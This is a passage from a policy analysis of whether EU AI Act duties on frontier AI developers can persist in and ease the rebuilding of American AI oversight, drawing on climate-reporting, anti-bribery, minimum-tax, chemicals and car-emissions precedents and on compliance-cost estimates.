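The European answer is convincing on the legal right to regulate but less convincing on the loss of democratic choice. Americans' freedom to choose a different rule means little if no company finds it profitable to offer a model under that rule. How much Americans lose depends on what the European rule requires. They lose almost nothing when a developer tests a model for weapons risks or protects its weights from theft, but more when it decides which political requests a model should refuse.

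Filters on political requests are also among the easiest practices for developers to limit to Europe. The sovereignty objection is therefore usually weakest for the duties most likely to reach Americans. The exception is a value judgement trained into a model used in both markets, because the developer cannot remove it for Americans by changing a setting. If the AI Office required such training to prevent manipulation, Americans would have a much stronger complaint than they have against the present duties.

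An American law with the same testing duties would largely remove the objection, because American voters could then change it. Polls suggest support for such a law, but a poll showing that most people worry about AI is no substitute for a vote in Congress. Until Congress acts, European rules can preserve some safety practices in America, though without the consent of American voters.

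## Comparable cases: climate reporting, bribery and minimum tax

Enforcement of the AI Act is too recent to show whether its rules will outlast American opposition. Rules on climate reporting, foreign bribery and corporate tax have longer records. In all three areas, the US government stepped back in 2025 from a policy it had supported, while foreign rules still bound American multinationals. The important facts in each case are what the US government dropped, which foreign rule remained, what American companies did, and whether the foreign rule survived.

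### Climate reporting

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 by three votes to two. The rule would have required almost all public companies to report their climate risks and the costs they incurred from severe weather, and some to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions as well. Opponents sued, and within a month the SEC suspended the rule until the courts decided.

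On 27 March 2025, after Trump took office, the agency voted to stop defending the rule, which its acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, called "costly and unnecessarily intrusive" (Newsfile's *SEC Votes to End Defense of Climate Disclosure Rules* (2025)). The appeals court put the case on hold in September. In May 2026 the agency proposed to rescind the whole rule (the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026)), which no company has ever had to comply with.

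The main foreign rule was the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which requires companies to report on their environmental and social risks and effects. It also covers companies from outside the EU that sell enough there. The Commission proposed cutting it back in February 2025, a month before the SEC's vote, and the amending law entered into force on 18 March 2026. The thresholds below come from Cooley (2025), ESG Today's *Omnibus Cuts Non-EU Companies in the Scope of CSRD from 10,000 to 1,200*, and the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026).

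| Who must report | Original directive | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Those above two of three limits: 250 employees, €50m turnover, €25m balance sheet | Those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450m turnover |
| Non-EU companies | More than €150m turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary or branch there with €40m | More than €450m turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary or branch there with more than €200m |

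The accounting firm Grant Thornton estimated that the Commission's proposal would cut the number of companies covered by about 80%, from more than 49,000 to fewer than 10,000. The final law went further, and the law firm Proskauer estimated that it would leave only 5% to 10% of the original companies covered.

American companies fared about the same. EFRAG, the body that advises the Commission on reporting standards, expects the number of non-EU companies covered to fall by about 88%, from more than 10,000 to roughly 1,200. Pransky writes in *The CSRD For Non-EU Firms Is Narrower* that between 350 and 450 of those will be American. EFRAG has only recently resumed work on the standard for these companies, so they do not yet know exactly what they will have to report.

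The companies that remain will probably report less too. In July 2026 the Commission adopted standards for EU companies with over 60% fewer mandatory items of information. It expects the change to cut each company's reporting costs by more than 30% (European Commission, *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards*, 2026).

It is harder to find out what American companies did after the SEC gave up. SEC staff searched annual reports for terms such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas" and found at least one in 47% of reports filed in 2024 and 48% of those filed in 2025. Among the largest listed companies, the share rose from 79% to 81%. These figures are weak evidence that companies kept reporting voluntarily, because most large companies file in February or March, so many of the 2025 reports came before the SEC's vote. The search also could not distinguish a detailed account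 from a single sentence, as the SEC acknowledges, and older rules already require companies to disclose climate risks that matter to investors.

Emissions data are more informative but end sooner. Of about 5,400 companies that the SEC matched to a commercial database, 21% disclosed emissions for 2022 and 23% for 2023. In 2023 the share was 55% among the largest companies and 1% among small and newly listed ones. Many large companies were therefore publishing emissions before any general federal rule required it. Some may have been preparing for the CSRD and others responding to investors. Disclosures from 2026 onwards may also reflect a Californian law that requires large companies to disclose their emissions from that year.

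The European retreat also affected the American debate. When the SEC adopted its rule in 2024, it acknowledged that foreign laws could lower the cost of complying, because companies covered by both would already have some of the information. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC cited the European cuts as a reason to doubt those savings and as evidence that detailed climate rules were a mistake. The rebuilding claim therefore also applies in reverse, since restoring a domestic rule looks more expensive when the foreign one shrinks. The SEC's new leaders had already opposed the rule, so the European cuts probably gave them another argument but did not change their minds.

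American pressure may have contributed to the European cuts, since the EU promised in an August 2025 trade statement to try to keep the CSRD from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. But the Commission had proposed the cuts six months earlier, their stated purpose was European competitiveness, and most of the companies they relieved were European.

### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. On 10 February 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the Act for 180 days and to rewrite its enforcement guidelines. Congress did not change the Act, but the guidelines the department issued in June direct prosecutors towards bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American competitors or threatens national security, and away from routine business practices in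 other countries.

American companies remained subject to foreign bribery laws, including the especially far-reaching UK Bribery Act 2010. The Act covers any company that does part of its business in the UK, even if the company is American and the bribe was paid in a third country. If someone acting for the company pays a bribe to win it business, the company commits an offence unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. This defence gives a multinational a strong reason to keep a worldwide compliance programme, because it cannot know in advance where an employee will offer a bribe.

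On 20 March 2025, less than six weeks after Trump's order, British, French and Swiss prosecutors set up a joint task force. Its founding statement, the Serious Fraud Office's *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025), has the agencies' leaders exchange strategy and a working group propose cooperation on cases, and it lets other agencies join by invitation. It creates no new legal powers and does not mention the United States.

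The law firm White & Case, in *A new sheriff in town*, nonetheless read it as a clear message that the American pause did not make bribery acceptable. The timing supports that reading, although Jean-François Bohnert, who heads the French agency, said in a Serious Fraud Office press release that the three had already worked together on cases for ten years. They could act quickly because they already had the laws, the staff and the contacts.

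The task force's announcement and the law firm's advice do not show whether American companies kept their compliance programmes intact, trimmed them or neglected them. White & Case warned its clients against complacency, but a firm that sells compliance advice would probably do so whatever its clients were doing. Finding out what companies did would require figures on compliance budgets, staff and internal investigations at the same companies from before and after February 2025.

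Even steady budgets would not prove that British law was the reason, because American law also gives a cautious company a reason to keep its programme while enforcement is weak. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a company that pays a bribe in early 2026 can be charged until early 2031, two years after Trump leaves office. Frontier developers had no such domestic reason once Trump revoked Biden's order, because a later president cannot punish them for reports they did not file in the meantime.

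The foreign bribery laws stayed in force during the American pause in enforcement, but the task force's founding doesn't show whether they replaced American enforcement. The United States had long brought the largest foreign bribery cases, and three smaller agencies would need years of successful prosecutions to have the same deterrent effect.

### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to tax the profits of large multinationals at 15% or more in every country where they operate. They negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The Biden administration supported the plan, but Congress never enacted it. Many other countries began applying it in 2024.

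The plan gives governments three ways to collect the difference when a company pays less than 15%:

- **Domestic top-up tax:** the country where the company earns the profit collects the difference itself.
- **Income inclusion rule:** a country where the group has a parent company collects it.
- **Undertaxed profits rule:** other countries where the group operates collect whatever is left.

Trump declared on his first day back in office that the agreement had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax, Section 899, on investors and companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to Americans. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American corporate groups from the second and third rules, and Congress dropped Section 899 from its budget bill.

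The wider group of 147 countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. American groups no longer face the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later, but they must still pay domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). The EU has confirmed that the exemption applies under its own minimum tax law, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

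Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside the deductions that the rules allow, its tax is €10 million below the minimum. If that country has a domestic top-up tax, it collects the €10 million as before. If it doesn't, a European country where the group has a subsidiary could previously have claimed the money under the undertaxed profits rule. Since 2026 it can't, and any further tax on that profit is up to the US government.

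The official justification for the exemption is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown (2026). This has some basis, since the United States does have minimum taxes of its own. But it had them before 2025, and other governments accepted them as sufficient only after Congress had drafted the retaliatory tax. As of 5 January, only the US system had received this recognition, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). Critics say the deal exempts powerful multinationals and will cost governments billions in revenue, RegFollower reports.

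American companies could not ignore the rules while governments negotiated, and Grant Thornton advises that they must still comply fully for 2024 and 2025, with the first filings due from June 2026. Many must therefore have built systems for calculating their tax in every country just before the exemption made part of that work unnecessary. They will still need some of the same figures for domestic top-up taxes, but it is not yet known how many will keep the systems running in full.

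### Which rules held

| | Climate reporting | Foreign bribery | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington dropped | Its defence of a rule that had never taken effect | New investigations for up to 180 days, then many types of case | Its support for the 2021 agreement |
| Foreign rule that remained | The EU's CSRD | British, French and Swiss bribery laws | Minimum taxes in the EU and elsewhere |
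| What American companies did | Many already disclosed emissions; little is known about the period after the SEC's vote | Unknown | Had to prepare full filings for 2024 and 2025 |
| Did the foreign rule survive? | For 5% to 10% of the companies | Yes | Domestic top-up taxes did; American groups are exempt from the other two rules |

Only the bribery laws remained intact. One likely reason is that experienced prosecutors were already enforcing them and needed no new legislation to continue. That cannot be the full explanation, because the minimum tax also had established authorities to enforce it.

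The bribery laws also faced less opposition. An honest company has to pay for training and checks, but it doesn't have to file a long public report every year or pay more tax. Few executives want to argue publicly for allowing bribery. The CSRD, by contrast, imposed a yearly cost on tens of thousands of European companies, which could complain to their own governments. The minimum tax cost large American companies an amount they could calculate precisely, and Washington could threaten to take a similar amount from foreigners.

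How a coalition of states makes decisions may matter more than its size in protecting rules from American pressure. The minimum tax had by far the largest coalition of the three, but its members had agreed on common rules and were willing to change them together. Once the United States had persuaded the other six members of the G7, the rest followed. The CSRD was similarly exposed, because one amendment changed it for all 27 EU member states. To weaken the bribery laws, the United States would have to persuade Britain, France and Switzerland separately, and each government would have to instruct its prosecutors or change its law.

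Geography helps explain which part of the minimum tax survived. Each country kept the right to tax profits earned on its own territory but gave up claims on American groups' profits elsewhere. The UK Bribery Act is an exception, since it covers bribes paid anywhere in the world. But British prosecutors use that power in occasional cases against suspected wrongdoers, whereas the minimum tax applied to every large American group every year.

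Three cases are far too few to separate these explanations. The bribery laws differ from the other two rules in their enforcers, costs, opponents and decision-making, so any of these differences could be the one that mattered. The cases are also not a random sample, because they come from fields where the US government had recently withdrawn and the foreign rule was prominent enough to attract attention. Quieter rules may have survived without anyone writing about them.

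These cases are also poor evidence about what companies do after a repeal, because the United States did not repeal a working rule in any of them. The SEC's rule never took effect, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is still law, and Congress never adopted the global minimum tax. But the tax case alone is enough to reject the claim that foreign rules will always hold, whatever Washington does.

The AI Act's duties on frontier developers resemble the minimum tax more than the bribery laws. The AI Office is new, one amendment could change the duties throughout the EU, and the duties fall mainly on a few American companies that can ask Washington for help. European businesses have less reason to attack these duties than they had to attack the CSRD, which may be part of why the Digital Omnibus left them alone. But those businesses also have little reason to defend the duties if Washington offers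 lower tariffs in return for concessions. In a bargain like the tax deal, the EU might recognise American testing as equivalent to its own and exempt American developers from some duties. That would be a worse trade for the EU than the tax exemption, because American minimum taxes are binding law, while federal testing of frontier models and the White House Accord are voluntary. The EU would probably give up its disputed claim over tests in American laboratories before its duties on models sold to Europeans, which resemble the domestic top-up tax.

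## Compliance costs and the rebuilding of American oversight

The claim that the AI Act could make American oversight easier to rebuild is partly about money. If developers can reuse their expensive European compliance systems, a later American rule would cost them much less than if they had to start from scratch, and they would have less reason to fight it. Frontier developers do not seem to have published what the AI Act costs them. The available figures are estimates, and most concern other laws or other kinds of AI.

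### What the duties cost

The most detailed estimate for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted strict rules for these models, so it had a reason to estimate low costs, although it tried to err on the high side. It estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that it considered the most demanding version under negotiation. For the smallest model in the table, it assumed that five extra people on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on tests. It also allowed for a second outside evaluation in case a model failed the first.

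| Training operations | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61m | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.82m | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234m | €0.48m | €0.14m | €0.36m | €0.98m | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993m | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | €1.41m | 0.07% |

The percentages make compliance look cheaper than it is, because the investment figures include the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. The estimate also leaves out safety work that developers were already doing. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too low, since compliance for the largest model would then cost about €14 million, or roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's half-year revenue.

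American officials expected the reporting duties Biden imposed to be cheap too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, and estimated that all the affected companies together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on them. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million for the whole industry. The estimate did not include the tests behind the reports.

There seems to be no official estimate of what the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cost developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of its law covered the state's own costs, several of which it listed as unknown. The nearest Californian figure comes from the state's privacy rules. According to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, state economists expected a firm's first risk assessment to take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800. That estimate may be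 reasonable for a shop that profiles its customers, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one high-risk AI system would cost roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The Code of Practice gives no figure for frontier models, noting only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

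Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable" but thinks the total burden of AI rules could reach billions of dollars. This is consistent with The Future Society's low figures, because a rule that costs thousands of businesses a modest sum each can cost the economy more than a rule that costs five developers a few million dollars.

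Surveys from before the GDPR took effect produced much larger figures per company. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC surveyed 200 American multinationals, and 68% expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on preparing. Another 9% expected to spend more. The International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. These were budgets and forecasts, so they don't show what companies finally spent. An old multinational also had to find personal data in hundreds of systems, whereas a frontier developer has to document a few models. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so spending on a foreign rule is not enough to bring about a domestic one.

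Delay could cost a developer far more than any of this. At its half-year rate, Anthropic takes in about $627 million a week. If a new model raised revenue by 5%, which is only a guess, each week of waiting would cost about $31 million, nearly twenty times The Future Society's figure for the largest model. A developer's opposition to a new rule may therefore depend less on the paperwork than on whether it must wait for an answer before release.

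### Which costs a later rule could reuse

Compliance spending falls into three groups:

- **Fixed costs** pay for things a developer builds once, such as a safety framework, a set of tests and a system for managing quality.
- **Per-model costs** pay for running the tests, hiring outside evaluators and writing the Model Report.
- **Per-jurisdiction costs** pay for local lawyers, a local representative and each regulator's own forms and deadlines.

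The only clearly fixed cost in The Future Society's estimate is a quality management system, at about €330,000, or 23% of the total for the largest model. Most of the other spending recurs with every model, so it does less to build lasting compliance capacity. European and American regulators can still use the same test result while the model is on sale, provided the American regulator accepts a test designed for Europe.

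A simple formula gives the cost of setting up for a new rule:

**new cost = (1 − overlap) × fixed cost + adaptation cost**

Overlap is the share of the new rule's fixed cost that existing systems already cover. Adaptation cost is what the company spends to fit those systems to the new regulator, and the formula includes this cost even when there is no overlap. If the fixed cost is 100 and the adaptation cost is 10, a company with nothing to reuse pays 110, while one with 80% overlap pays 30.

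| Overlap | New cost, if adaptation costs 10 | New cost, if adaptation costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 140 |
| 50% | 60 | 90 |
| 80% | 30 | 60 |

In the right-hand column, two governments want similar things but define them differently. Even with 80% overlap, the company pays twice as much as it would if the definitions were compatible. American legislators could keep adaptation costs low by copying European definitions, but they would have to be willing to acknowledge doing so.

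The formula leaves out waiting time. If Congress required a separate American review before each release, European files might shorten that review but would not remove it.

### How far the European and American rules overlap

The table below uses CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks to estimate roughly how much EU and American state requirements overlap. A requirement gets one point if complying with the EU version would largely satisfy the states' version, half a point if it would help, and zero if a developer could not count on it to help. The points are a judgement based on the comparison and do not come from CSIS.

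| Requirement | European rules | State laws | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Publishing it | In summary, where necessary | Yes, with redactions | 1 |
| Assessing severe risks | Four named risks and a search for others | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | 1 |
| Reducing those risks | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Securing the model | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Keeping records | Ten years | Generally the model's life plus five years | 1 |
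| Reporting incidents | Two to fifteen days | 72 hours in New York; 15 days in California and Illinois, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger | ½ |
| Outside review | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Required in Illinois; California and New York ask only for disclosure | ½ |
| Internal use | Disputed | California requires summaries of risk assessments | 0 |

The total is seven out of nine, or 78%, which is close to the figure in the worked example. But the requirements do not cost the same. If the last three made up half of a new rule's fixed cost, the overlap would fall to 67%, and the company in the example would pay 43 instead of 32.

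Differences in scope matter less than they seem to, because a developer that meets the European standard has usually done more than an American rule would require. European law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. A developer that had complied only with California's law would have a harder time meeting the European standard.

Incident reporting is an exception, because most American deadlines are shorter. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but New York's law allows only 72 hours if it covers the same breach. The developer can send both regulators the same facts, but it needs staff who can establish them two days sooner.

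These figures still overstate Europe's contribution, because American developers already comply with state laws. California's and New York's laws have the same scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Both use the same computing threshold and define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that is ready to comply with one is nearly ready to comply with the other.

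Suppose Congress passed a law so similar to California's that a developer's systems for complying with California's law already met 90% of the new requirements. Its systems for complying with European law might meet 78%, but these would mostly be the same requirements. If the European systems met only 5% that the Californian systems did not, Europe's contribution would be 5%, not 78%.

Congress may well follow this route. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. CSIS reports that the draft's section on frontier models has the same main elements as the state laws and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

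European compliance would matter more if a federal law went further than the states have. Many developers already assess manipulation and arrange outside evaluations for Europe, even for models below California's threshold. European compliance would also matter if the administration defeated the state laws in court before Congress had replaced them. The European duties would then keep the shared work going, although this support for the rebuilding claim would come from the persistence claim.

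Even a large overlap saves a large developer little. If a new American rule cost as much as The Future Society's largest model, €1.41 million, reusing 80% of the work would save about €1.1 million, which Anthropic earns in roughly twenty minutes. The saving would have to be a hundred times larger to plausibly change the company's view of a bill.

### OpenAI's letter to California

The best evidence of how a company uses European compliance in American politics is a letter OpenAI sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025, while California was still debating its law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote that the company had just announced it would sign the Code of Practice, which he said "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

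That sentence supports the part of the rebuilding claim about costs, since a developer said the overlap was large. But Lehane used it to argue for fewer legal duties in the United States. He asked California to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed a framework like the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Either signing the Code or voluntarily agreeing to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test a model could have replaced compliance with the whole state law, and OpenAI already had a testing agreement. In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) listed the federal agreement before the Code and credited American leadership for the emerging global standards. The company seems to have wanted relief from state law more than to promote the European approach.

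nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay on the letter, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Harmonisation means that governments agree on definitions and cut duplicate paperwork while each keeps the power to enforce its own law. Under substitution, a company that satisfies one government automatically satisfies the other. OpenAI was asking for substitution, which would have turned a foreign minimum into a domestic maximum. If the Europeans later weakened the Code, California's protection would have weakened with it, without a vote in Sacramento.

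The essay also objects that the Code is voluntary and requires less public disclosure than California's bill. It is right about disclosure, because developers send most of their European records to the AI Office. Although signing the Code is voluntary, it is a way of complying with a binding law. But the Commission could not enforce that law against frontier developers until August 2026, seven months after California's own law took effect. During those months, California would have given up its own enforcement and relied on a regulator that couldn't yet fine them. Lehane also asked that developers get credit for signing the Code, whether or not they followed it.

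Lehane's better argument was that a state cannot run tests that require classified information. The essay largely accepts this but argues that a state can still make companies publish their safety plans and report incidents, and bar them from retaliating against whistleblowers.

The California law Newsom signed in September gave Code signatories no exemption. Developers have to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who reveal serious risks. According to the California Legislature's text, large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

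California's law lets state officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. The law has no such option for European rules, although it requires developers to explain how they take international standards into account. Work done to comply with European rules can therefore help a company meet California's requirements, but does not exempt the company from them.

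Industry pressure still weakened the bill by other means. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped the duty to hire an auditor. The audits would not have begun until 2030.

A year later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more oversight without mentioning Europe. He called for slower development and promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Constantin (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had been European law since August 2025. She overstates the resemblance, because Article 55 does not require a company to take evaluators into its offices or to leave them free to publish.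 But if European compliance made American rules easier to accept, Amodei would have had good reason to tell Washington that his company was already complying with similar ones.

### The Accord's deadlines

The White House Accord of September 2026 offers a more direct test, because European law already requires several of the measures it sets out for companies. Mascellino describes four layers that a company should have: controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

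The text set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | Closest European practice |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The Code's rules on who is responsible for risk |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Independent evaluation of the model |
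| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Safety framework |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Limits on risk that the developer sets beforehand |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee | Oversight of risk by a board, such as that of OpenAI Ireland |

There is little sign that the Accord draws on European work, although the two sets of commitments look alike. No European source appears in the published accounts of it. Its structure is closer to American corporate auditing than to Article 55, since listed companies have long had internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The passage about models that hack into other systems followed the summer's incidents.

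Under the Code, an independent evaluator tests what a model can do, while the Accord's auditor examines whether the company's controls work. The same firm could do both, and a developer that already has European evaluators may find an auditor more quickly. But a European evaluation would need further work to count as the American audit.

The companies' differing positions on the Code allow a small natural experiment. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed at least its safety chapter, while Meta and Nvidia signed none of it. If preparing for the European rules helps, the signatories should meet the deadlines with fewer new hires and more detailed standards. Nvidia would be the more useful comparison, because Meta must meet the AI Act's duties on its frontier models even though it did not sign the Code.

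Meeting the deadlines will not prove much by itself, because a company can hire an auditor quickly and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House could set such short deadlines partly because it required so little.

Politics matters more than the deadlines for rebuilding American oversight. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, raised two objections unrelated to the cost of a second compliance system: that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, and that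 consensus was elusive.

### Two precedents: chemicals and cars

The United States reformed its chemicals law after companies had spent years complying with a stricter European one. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict an existing chemical only after meeting a heavy burden of proof. The EPA spent years preparing a ban on asbestos, most of which a federal court threw out in 1991. The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, reversed the burden by requiring companies to register their chemicals and supply safety data to keep selling them in Europe.

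Congress reformed the American law in June 2016, nine years after REACH began. The House passed the bill by 403 votes to 12. By then, large American manufacturers had prepared safety files for Europe, so they could hardly argue that such files were impossible to produce. This reform is the best historical support for the rebuilding claim.

But the chemical industry had other reasons to support reform. States were passing their own restrictions, retailers were removing products that worried customers, and the bill limited what states could do once the EPA had taken up a chemical. Developers who want one federal AI law instead of many state laws have a similar motive, and they would have it even without the AI Act.

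Congress did not copy REACH either. The 2016 law still leaves the EPA to choose chemicals, evaluate them and show that they pose an unreasonable risk. European data could inform those evaluations, but the European Chemicals Agency publishes mainly summaries, and the full studies often belong to groups of companies. Nine years of complying with REACH had prepared companies for the new law better than it had prepared the EPA, which struggled with the work. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because it had not planned properly for the staff it needed.

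The car industry recovered much faster from a loosening of the rules. Under President Obama, federal standards required carmakers to cut emissions by about 5% a year. Trump's first administration lowered the requirement to 1.5% in 2020. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had already agreed with California to cut emissions nationwide by 3.7% a year. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in a court case over California's right to set its own standards.

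The four companies took a political risk. The Justice Department investigated whether their agreement broke competition law, and dropped the case five months later. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, General Motors changed sides within weeks.

Biden's EPA adopted stricter standards in December 2021, eleven months after he took office. The agency could cite the California agreement as evidence that carmakers were able to meet them, but it also had the Clean Air Act, experienced engineers and a laboratory for testing cars. A later administration would not start with equivalents on that scale for frontier AI. The car case suggests that companies' continued compliance helps a government rebuild oversight when the government has kept its legal authority, expertise and testing capacity.

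More recent events are less encouraging. In 2025 Congress revoked California's permission for its stricter car rules and cut the penalty for missing federal fuel economy standards to zero. That December, Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges as it scaled back its electric vehicle plans, citing weak demand, high costs and changes in regulation. At the same time, it was planning new electric cars for Europe. Cars are easier to separate by market than frontier models, but Ford's decision shows how quickly a company may abandon even a large investment in the American version of its product.

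Neither case is a clean test, because California is an American state whose rules carmakers could not easily avoid, and the chemicals law was weak but never repealed. The cases differ most in how much the EPA had to build for itself, and the speed of the two recoveries fits that difference better than it fits the amount companies had spent.

### What companies cannot rebuild

A developer's compliance system cannot give American officials the power to enter a building, demand a document or stop a release. Only a law can give them that power for more than one presidency. A developer might voluntarily share with them everything it sends to EU regulators, but it could stop as soon as the information became embarrassing.

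The government also needs people who can tell a good safety assessment from a bad one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist and assessors who have not yet been trained and certified. The institute expects this work to take several years. If it is right, saving developers a few months of preparation would hardly make real oversight start sooner.

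The US government, however, already has some experience testing frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began working with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under Biden, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the center and renegotiated its agreements with the companies but kept both, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center's staff have therefore kept testing new models through the change of government. This experience may be worth more to a future regulator than any documents held in Brussels, and it owes little to European law. But the center's access to models depends on developers' consent.

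Europe could help American oversight most by building expertise outside government. The Code's requirement for independent evaluators gives testing firms paying customers, as the Accord and Illinois's law may. Those firms can later work for an American regulator, and their staff can join one. A developer's own safety team is less useful because a regulator needs people who do not depend on the company they are judging.

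Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep confidential much of the information that developers send it. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an agreement that protects it. Even then, an American agency would see only what the Europeans had requested, which might not include what it needed to know about American military networks or power stations.

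The simplest solution would be for Congress to make developers hand over their own copies of the technical files, which European law requires them to keep for ten years. The file on a model that went on sale in 2026 should still exist in 2036, when American inspectors could use it to learn how the risks had changed. They could not get the AI Office's internal assessments from the developer, including the office's reasons for accepting an answer or not pursuing a case.
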